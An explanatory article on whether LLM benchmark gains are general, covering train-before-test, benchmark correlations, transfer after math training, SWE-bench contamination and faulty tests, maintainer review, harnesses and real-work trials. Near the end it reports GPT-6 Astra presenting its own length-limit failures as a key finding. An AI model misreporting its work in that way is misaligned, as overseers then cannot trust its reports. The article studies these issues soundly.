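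Wang and Heckel then examined models that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same practice, the gap nearly vanished. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity with the task. But their method also trains the base model to solve mathematics problems, so the gains may be real but easy to reproduce. The published scores also came from other teams' tests, so differences in test conditions may explain part of the change in the gap.

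Some gains remained. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent lead even though the tests limited answers to about 3,000 tokens, which may have held back models that reason at length.

The method also has practical limits. On a set of clinical cases, one model trained without the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because always giving the same answer guarantees a majority. Majority voting is also unsuitable for tasks such as writing code, where two correct programs may look different. The method is faster than ordinary fine-tuning, though. For one small model on GSM8k, direct testing took 19 minutes, the new method about two hours, and fine-tuning plus testing more than ten hours.

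### Comparing closed models

All of these methods change a model's weights, which the developers of many leading commercial models keep private. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models. A customer could send each company the same examples, but would have little control over how each one used them. The largest model in the train-before-test study had 14 billion parameters, so it is unknown how well the results apply to the strongest models.

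A simpler option is to put worked examples in the prompt, which doesn't require access to the weights. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* reports how much this helps on the five benchmarks whose original rankings agreed least with the others. The table shows each one's average tau with the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | No examples | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning | Share of fine-tuning's improvement that five examples brought |
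|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions Open | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 41% |
| MRPC | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 14% |
| WiC | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 53% |
| QNLI | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 48% |
| QQP | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 56% |

On average, giving a model five examples produced about 40% of the improvement that fine-tuning did, but it hardly helped on MRPC. If the ranking of two models changes when they are given examples, their training probably prepared them for the task to different degrees.

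A buyer could also change the format of the questions, asking them once with lettered options and once without, and have someone grade the written answers. If one model leads only when it can choose a letter, its lead is unlikely to carry over to work that requires written answers.

Buyers who will use a model as released don't need to remove the effects of practice. If a model does better on a sample of their own work, in the form it usually arrives in, it doesn't matter to them whether the advantage comes from general ability or from practice on similar tasks.

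## Finding out whether a gain is general or specific

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, but this doesn't show that raising a model's score on one benchmark would raise its scores on the rest. A larger model trained on more text tends to improve at nearly everything, so its scores in mathematics and law rise together even if training on mathematics doesn't make it better at law.

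In the invented example below, each model from A to E is larger than the one before, and none has had special training for either test.

| Model | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 38 |
| B | 40 | 46 |
| C | 50 | 54 |
| D | 60 | 62 |
| E | 70 | 70 |
| C after extra training in mathematics | 65 | 54 |

Among A to E, a model that scores ten points higher in mathematics scores eight points higher in law, and the correlation is a perfect 1. A developer then trains a copy of C on mathematics problems alone. Its mathematics score rises by 15 points, and the pattern among the other models predicts a rise of 12 in law, but its law score doesn't change. Someone who used the mathematics test to choose between this copy and D would pick the copy, which scores eight points lower in law. Adding the copy to the other five models lowers the correlation only to 0.92.

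Factor analysis, a method from psychological testing, makes the same point in a formula. It treats a model's score on a benchmark, measured in standard deviations from the average, as

x = λg + u

Here g is the model's general ability, λ (the *loading*) is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and u is everything specific to that benchmark. If the specific parts of two benchmarks are unrelated, only a gain in g carries over from one to the other, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.85 therefore have a correlation of 0.72, even if training for one never helps with the other.

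Because a correlation is the same in both directions, it also can't show whether training on one task helps another more than the reverse. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose by about 20 points whichever subject it was trained on. Its scores on the logic and puzzle tests rose mainly when it was trained on that kind of question.

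### One factor behind most scores

The research group Epoch AI calculated Spearman's rho for every pair in a set of about 15 benchmarks, and the median was 0.73. The median was only modestly higher for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests (0.79), than for benchmarks in different categories (0.68).

Some of these figures come from as few as five models. Epoch also points out that the figures depend on how far apart the models' release dates are. METR's estimate of the length of tasks that models can complete covers models from 2019 to 2025, and a 2019 model would score below a 2025 one on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so there is more room for its ranking to differ from those of other benchmarks.

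The high correlations led Epoch to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on how far its capability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty. The index's median correlation with the individual benchmarks is 0.90. A high figure is expected because the index is calculated from those benchmarks, but the lowest correlation was only 0.46.

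Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, applies a similar idea to single questions. The chance of a right answer is

σ(d(θ − z))

where θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty, d is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, applied this approach to 6,612 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training) and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. Ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power. An estimate of ability from one benchmark could also predict scores on others designed to measure the same thing. This is useful for forecasting what more general training will do, but it leaves open what happens after training aimed at one benchmark.

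Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 model configurations (models at a particular setting, such as a level of reasoning effort) with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The average rho between benchmarks was 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared.

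Release date alone explained about half of the variation in that first factor. After Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of the drop is very uncertain, as the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Newer models also have better data and training methods, so much of what the adjustment removes is real progress. Still, part of the agreement between benchmarks arises because newer models tend to score higher, and that part is little help to a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month.

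### What the general factor leaves out

Estimates of how much variation one factor explains depend on which models and tests are included. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, while an analysis by Epoch AI puts it at about half. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. Those five exclude MMLU-Pro, which had a correlation of 0.04 with the coding test HumanEval. The estimates also depend on how the models were prepared. In the train-before-test study, giving models equal practice raised the first component's share.

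The second component in Epoch's analysis was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it did well on tests of multi-step computer work, such as OSWorld, and relatively badly on video, other visual tasks and the hardest mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch calls the component "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's priorities. This is some evidence that developers improve different abilities separately, though Epoch does not consider the evidence strong.

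*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) divides performance into eight factors. On all but one of them, adding parameters made little difference, and high scores reflected how well a model's training data and design suited the skill. For example, some models did well at general language understanding after intensive training on short classification exercises. According to *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an earlier study with three factors, a change to a model can improve one ability and impair another.

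Zhu also tested whether the smaller factors help with prediction. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with several steps and tools. Zhu held out each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically significant with the best-fitting method but disappeared with methods based on decision trees. The average therefore provides most of the predictive power, although Epoch later found that two models with similar scores on its index performed quite differently on tasks from Epoch's own work.

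### Common sense tests and the tasks they should predict

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans tested whether common sense benchmarks predict anything that general ability does not. They used 23 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from six families (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral).

Each model was tested on four well-known benchmarks. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to, and HellaSwag tests whether it can tell how an everyday scene continues. Social IQA covers social situations, and Physical IQA covers the use of objects. Each model was also tested on a revised version of each benchmark, in which researchers had reworded the questions or filtered out bad ones. The controls were three other tests, one each on grammar, science, and mathematics and logic.

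The eight target tasks depend on unstated everyday knowledge. The researchers scored most of them by accuracy and by macro-F1, which gives rare and common answer categories equal weight.

| Task | What the model has to work out | Questions | Did common sense scores help with an unseen family? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a person wrongly believes | about 192 | Yes, on both measures |
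| TRIP | Whether a series of physical events is plausible | about 100 | Yes, on both measures |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | about 201 | Somewhat, on both measures |
| Implicature | What a sentence suggests without stating it | about 121 | On macro-F1 only |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | about 64 | On macro-F1 only |
| TimeDial | Which expression of time fits a conversation | 60 | On accuracy, the only measure used |
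| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm a remark contains | about 100 | No |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | No |

The revised benchmarks mostly ranked the models as the originals had, and they were no better at predicting the eight tasks. WinoWhat, a reworded WinoGrande, ranked the models differently and was a worse predictor. Its correlation with False Beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. Revising these four benchmarks did not make them more useful for choosing a model, though it may well be worthwhile for other reasons.

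A model's rank typically changes by six or seven places between a common sense benchmark and a task. This is only a little better than chance, since two unrelated rankings of 23 models would differ by an average of 7.7 places. The results vary widely between tasks, with strong positive correlations for False Beliefs and some negative ones for Implicature.

To control for general ability, Gevers and Daelemans removed from both sets of rankings whatever a model's size, family and control scores could predict, then checked whether the remainders were still correlated. None of the correlations was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But with 23 models and so many controls, only a very strong correlation could have reached significance.

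The last column of the table comes from a more practical test, in which the researchers fitted a formula to five families and used it to predict scores in the sixth. For False Beliefs, a formula with only size and control scores did worse than always guessing the average (R² of −0.28 for accuracy). Adding common sense scores raised R² to 0.48. For TRIP, it rose from 0.04 to 0.45. These figures are slightly optimistic because they are for the best of several formulas.

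Some of the failures may be due to the small number of questions. On CEI's 31 questions, chance alone typically moves a model's score by about nine points, so even a perfect benchmark could not have predicted the ranking well. But this can't explain all of them, because common sense scores predicted TRIP but not SARC7, even though the two have about the same number of questions.

A benchmark's subject was a poor guide to which tasks it predicted. Overall, the benchmarks correlated less strongly with tasks of their own type, such as social or physical reasoning, than with tasks of other types. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) found that the models that did best on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could rank nearly last on sentence-completion questions about the same subject.

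### Other abilities after training in mathematics

The most direct way to find out whether a gain is general is to train a model in one subject and test it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) began by testing more than 20 published models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved as much in other areas. Gains carried over better in models tuned with reinforcement learning than in models tuned with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions.

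Published models differ in many ways, so the team then trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned from correct solutions written by a stronger model. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks of each type.

| Type of benchmark | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
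|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both copies gained more than 20 points in mathematics, but one lost over half its score on the last group of tasks and the other improved. No correlation between benchmarks could have predicted both results. The supervised copy's gain in other reasoning is also narrower than it looks, because nearly all of it came from the planning test ACPBench. On the other three benchmarks in that group, it gained less than a point on average, while the copy trained with reinforcement learning gained more than nine.

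Huan and colleagues summarise such results with a "transferability index", the average relative gain on other tasks divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. The index can be misleading when the starting scores or the gains are small. A third copy, trained on solutions without long reasoning, had an index of 742% on other reasoning tasks, mostly because it improved so little in mathematics.

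*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the reinforcement learning experiment with the same base model and mathematics data. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Huan and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 |
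| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 |
| HaluEval | Spotting made-up information | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 |

Both trained models scored about 66% on ACPBench, but the untrained model scored 10.7% in one study and 54.3% in the other. Most of the 55-point gain in the first study therefore depends on how the team tested the untrained model. That model may have been able to do the task but failed to give its answers in the expected form. On IFEval and HaluEval, the two studies reported changes in opposite directions.

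Cheng and colleagues also trained a Gemma model on the same problems. On eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, its score moved in the opposite direction to the Qwen model's, although a few of these changes were tiny. The Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions and gained only a few points in mathematics, so there was less improvement that could carry over to the other benchmarks.

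Their explanation is that reinforcement learning makes a model use the strategies that earned rewards more often. Across 16 answers per question from the Qwen model, the average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after it. Performance on other tasks improves if the rewarded strategies suit them and worsens if they need a strategy that the model now rarely uses.

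Two other studies from 2026 question whether supervised fine-tuning is the weaker method. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found similarly weak carry-over when they trained Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass through 20,480 mathematics solutions. When they continued for eight passes, scores on many other benchmarks fell at first and then rose above their starting level. Coding accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.1% and IFEval from 64.2% to 68.9%. The trained models also became more likely to answer harmful requests. Training on a different, lower-quality set of mathematics solutions reduced coding accuracy to 20.4%.

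Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave supervised fine-tuning too little data. Reinforcement learning typically uses several attempts at each problem (eight in their experiment), while supervised fine-tuning uses one solution. When they trained the supervised model on as many attempts per problem, it did about as well as the reinforcement learning model on 12 general reasoning benchmarks, and with the best mixture of data it did better. However, at least 90% of that mixture came from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary.

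Answer format may matter here too. Reinforcement learning raised the average on the 12 benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8, and more than half of that gain came from MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. On MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 9.2% and one of the supervised models scored 1.1%. Random guessing among ten options would score about 10%, so that supervised model was probably giving answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

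### Checking a particular gain

With a table of published scores, a reader can start by controlling for general ability. The simplest measure of it is each model's average on benchmarks other than the two being compared. If r is the correlation between the benchmark and the target, and a and b are their correlations with that average, the correlation that remains is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

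If two tests correlate at r = 0.80 and their correlations with general ability are a = b = 0.85, their correlation after controlling for general ability is only 0.28. General ability accounts for most of the apparently close link between them. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other is a rougher way to control for general ability.

The remaining correlation could come from one developer whose models happen to be good at both tests. To check, one can leave out each family in turn, predict its target scores from the general average alone, and see whether adding the benchmark reduces the error. If it doesn't, the benchmark helps little in judging a model from a new developer. A few dozen models from half a dozen families give a rough answer at best.

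Showing what targeted training does, which neither check can do, requires testing the same model before and after the training, with the same prompts and length limits. Putting worked examples in the prompt makes it less likely that the untrained version loses points just for its answer format. Testing at several stages of training also helps, since an early result can be misleading. Successive versions of a commercial model are a poor substitute because developers usually change many things at once.

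The best comparison is with another copy of the model, trained for as long on something else. Ren and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on varied mathematics problems and another on Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, both with long written reasoning. The first copy gained 19 points on GPQA-Diamond's science questions, and the second gained nine. So nearly half of the gain in science did not require varied mathematics, and it may have come from learning to reason at length and check the result.

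## Checking gains against harder tests and real work

Software maintainers regularly decide which changes to accept, so researchers can check coding benchmark results by asking maintainers whether a model's work is good enough to use. Most benchmarks don't allow this check. Many models have also been tested on both an older coding benchmark and a harder successor, so researchers can see whether the models that lead on one also lead on the other.

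### What SWE-bench Verified measures

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets an *issue* (a bug report or request submitted to the project) and a copy of the project's code from before anyone resolved the issue. The model must write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code.

The scoring program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass if the patch solves the problem. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if the patch passes every test, and the model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

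OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

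In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a working patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

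The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, so the record of 80.9% was already close to the highest score a model was likely to get without guessing the missing details or having memorized them. Scores have since reached 93.9%, the figure Paul cites. A model can score that high only by passing at least 50 of the faulty tasks.

### Models that had seen the answers

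Some models had memorized the details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that was not in its description, and the model's written reasoning included both the setting and the approximate software version that introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns each. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the description.

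This is good evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how many points any model gained from it. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model remembered, so it's unclear whether contamination inflated the models' scores evenly enough to leave their ranking unchanged.

Contamination and faulty tests also make each other's effects worse. An unfair test that would otherwise penalise every model equally can favour contaminated ones, because it accepts a patch from a model that remembers the original fix but rejects a good patch from a model that solves the problem itself. OpenAI found some evidence that models which had seen a problem in training were more likely to pass for this reason.

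### The move to SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which works in much the same way but has longer tasks. Models score lower on Pro. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on Verified and 45.9% on Pro, using the same software to run the model. The article concludes that half the model's apparent skill was leakage, but this doesn't follow, because Pro's tasks are also harder and an uncontaminated model would have scored lower too. The models' ranking was more stable than their scores, and Paul found the same order on both benchmarks.

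The new benchmark did not stay useful for long either. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of those tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249 (34.1% of the total) to be broken. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 (27.4%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

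Some of these faults can raise the score. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete patch could pass. Errors in the two directions partly cancel in the average score, but they can still affect the ranking, because lenient tests help models that tend to leave work unfinished.

Contamination was rarer and milder on Pro than on Verified, but Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that both OpenAI and Anthropic have added footnotes about memorisation to their own Pro scores. Ganhotra also notes that OpenAI published its audit results without giving the verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone who had the models' results for each task could re-rank the models on the sound tasks alone and see whether the order changed.

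### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A patch can pass fair tests and still be unusable. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, covering 95 tasks, and decided whether they would merge each one (add it to the project). They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

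Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were 24.2 percentage points lower on average than their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The gap comes from problems the tests did not catch. Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke code elsewhere or did not properly solve the problem. Neither contamination nor a difference in the tasks can explain the gap, because the maintainers reviewed the same patches that were tested.

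The table compares the five models in the study. A model's *time horizon* is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon according to the tests | Time horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
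| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 comes first on both measures, but GPT-5 falls from second place to a tie for last. Of the ten pairs of models, six keep their order, three reverse and one ties, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.3. The horizons are rough estimates, and METR warns that most of the tasks are too similar in length to estimate horizons well. The top three models were also within three patches of each other on the tests, which is too close to rank them. But METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models', so its lower place is probably not just chance.

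Gains on the tests carried over to acceptance rates much more for some Claude models than for others. Both measures rose a lot from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 passed the tests nine more times than 3.7 Sonnet, but its acceptance rate was barely higher because many of its additional passing patches were poorly written. Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more times than Opus 4 and improved mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

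The maintainers in METR's study would have accepted few of the patches that the tests rejected. In a separate check of failed patches on 27 tasks, METR found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit may have differed because it covered only tasks that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are more likely to turn up. METR's sample was also small and not random.

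METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the patch. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may have changed since. An earlier METR study also compared test results with the group's own code reviews, but it covered one model and 18 much larger tasks, so its results are not directly comparable.

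### A benchmark that scores code quality

If the fault lies in the scoring, one remedy is a benchmark that scores what maintainers care about. The software company Cognition built FrontierCode to do this. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. Some of their criteria are *blocking*, and a patch that fails any of these gets zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of all the criteria.

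Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October. Its model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. Version 2.0 also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if an issue reports a bug that also exists in a similar piece of code, the model should find and fix both.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
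|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

Four of the 28 pairs of models changed order, which gives a tau of 0.71. One of these pairs, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek, was only 0.3 points apart on the older version. The other three all include SWE-2, Cognition's own model, which fell from third to sixth.

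Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) explains that SWE-2 is a version of Kimi K3 that the company trained further with reinforcement learning. SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1, 6.2 points on FrontierCode 2.0 and 4.5 points on another coding benchmark, DeepSWE 1.1. The gain from Cognition's training therefore carried over almost in full, which suggests that the company had not tuned SWE-2 to its own benchmark. SWE-2 fell in the ranking because Kimi K3 does badly on the harder tasks.

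This is some of the best evidence that a gain on a coding benchmark can carry over, because it compares one model before and after training. But Cognition ran the training and wrote both versions of FrontierCode, so the training may have included work similar to the new tasks. Epoch AI, which reviews other organisations' benchmarks, said in *FrontierCode 1.1* that it didn't have enough information to judge that version.

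Models can rank differently on a harder test of a different kind of programming. For FrontierCS 2, researchers at Berkeley deleted the main contribution from the code behind 48 published computer science papers and asked models to write something better. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 28 times, Gemini 4 Argon 26 times and GPT-6 Astra 22 times. Opus 5.5 also leads on FrontierCode 2.0, but there Gemini 4 Argon trails GPT-6 Astra by 16.5 points. Gemini 4 Argon's lead of four tasks out of 48 on FrontierCS 2 could be due to chance, but it is harder to explain by chance why GPT-6 Astra lost its whole 16.5-point lead. The work is also quite different, since FrontierCode requires tidy changes to somebody else's project, while FrontierCS 2 requires an original method that performs well.

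### Old tests near their ceiling

Terminal-Bench, which tests models on tasks they do by typing commands into a computer, shows how much models can differ even when nearly all of them score close to the maximum. The scores are from Cognition's announcement of SWE-2.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8 | 27.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4 | 55.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9 | 57.9 |
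| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | 37.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4 | 20.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 21.5 |
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5 | 7.6 |

The top six models on the older version are within 4.5 points of each other, but their scores on the newer version span 37.6 points. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Kimi K3, for example, grew from 1.6 points to 36.4. Five of the 21 pairs of models changed order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.52 between the two rankings. On the newer version, the model that came first on the older one scores less than half as much as the new leader.

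A ceiling explains why the gaps on the old version were so small. It doesn't fully explain why SWE-2 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra there, which could be due to chance or to more training on similar tasks. SWE-2's gain over Kimi K3 carried over here too. It scored 4.5 points higher than Kimi K3 on the old version and 5.8 points higher on the new one.

Readers can spot a ceiling without waiting for a new test, because the leading models' scores bunch together near it. The ceiling may be lower than 100% if some questions are faulty, as on SWE-bench Verified. A score above that level may reflect memorisation instead of skill.

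### From ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3

The opposite problem arises when a new test is so hard that nearly every model fails. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few examples of a visual pattern, and the model has to work out the rule. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games, all of which people can solve. The games have no instructions, so the player has to explore, discover the goal and plan how to reach it.

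The fall from 84.6% to 0.37% that Paul reports suggests that skill at the older puzzles helped little with the new games as first tested, though it doesn't establish that any single model did that much worse. Scores so close to zero are no more useful for ranking models than scores close to 100%, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the models' order on ARC-AGI-2 would hold on the new games.

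The low scores also depended on how the organisers ran the test. A *harness* is the software that passes a task to a model and stores what the model has done so far. The official harness let models carry forward only the notes they saved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised long histories. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's.

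In September, the organisers tested GPT-6 Astra with both the standard harness and one that preserved its reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other at the highest level of reasoning effort. At medium effort, the scores were 38.6% and 98.4%. The model and the games were the same, so the harness alone made a difference of about 36 points at the highest effort and 60 at medium.

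The higher score is more informative for someone who plans to use the model with its full memory. A standard harness gives every model the same setup, which helps when comparing them, but it may hold some models back more than others. If each company supplies its own harness, the ranking reflects differences in both the models and the harnesses.

The newest results are higher still. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the memory-preserving harness, about nine months after the benchmark came out. In the organisers' annual competitions, which require solutions that run offline, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and the winner on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. The same two teams took the top two places in both competitions, in opposite orders. This is weak evidence that skill at building systems for one version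 carries over to the other, since each team may have entered a different system in each competition.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Benchmark tasks usually come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and most office work has neither. Epoch AI therefore tested models on some of its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October with six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. For each task, graders used a list of requirements based on Epoch's standards for its employees. The score is the percentage of requirements met, and a task counts as ready to automate only at 100%.

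The second round, in November, also covered six models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Human graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two models score about the same on Epoch's own index of general capability, so the index did not predict this gap.

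One reason is that models with equal averages can have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, written when an earlier pair of models from the same companies came out, splits the index by subject. In that pair, GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but behind it in software engineering, 164 to 167. The two models tied at 65% in the October trial.

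The work also required judgement that benchmarks seldom test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran in October. The model set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from. In general, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones.

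The 17-point gap is uncertain because there are so few tasks. If the November round also had about 11 tasks, and the difference between two models typically varies by 25 points from task to task, the standard error of the average difference is 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be a little over two standard errors, which is enough to take seriously, but the true gap could still be five points or thirty.

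More tasks from Epoch would make the estimate more precise, but it would still describe one research organisation with its own house style. GDPx, another test of professional work, gave the opposite order. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis built it from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, although the model does badly at software engineering. Epoch's result is useful to an employer whose work resembles Epoch's, but a law firm would do better to run a similar trial on its own files.

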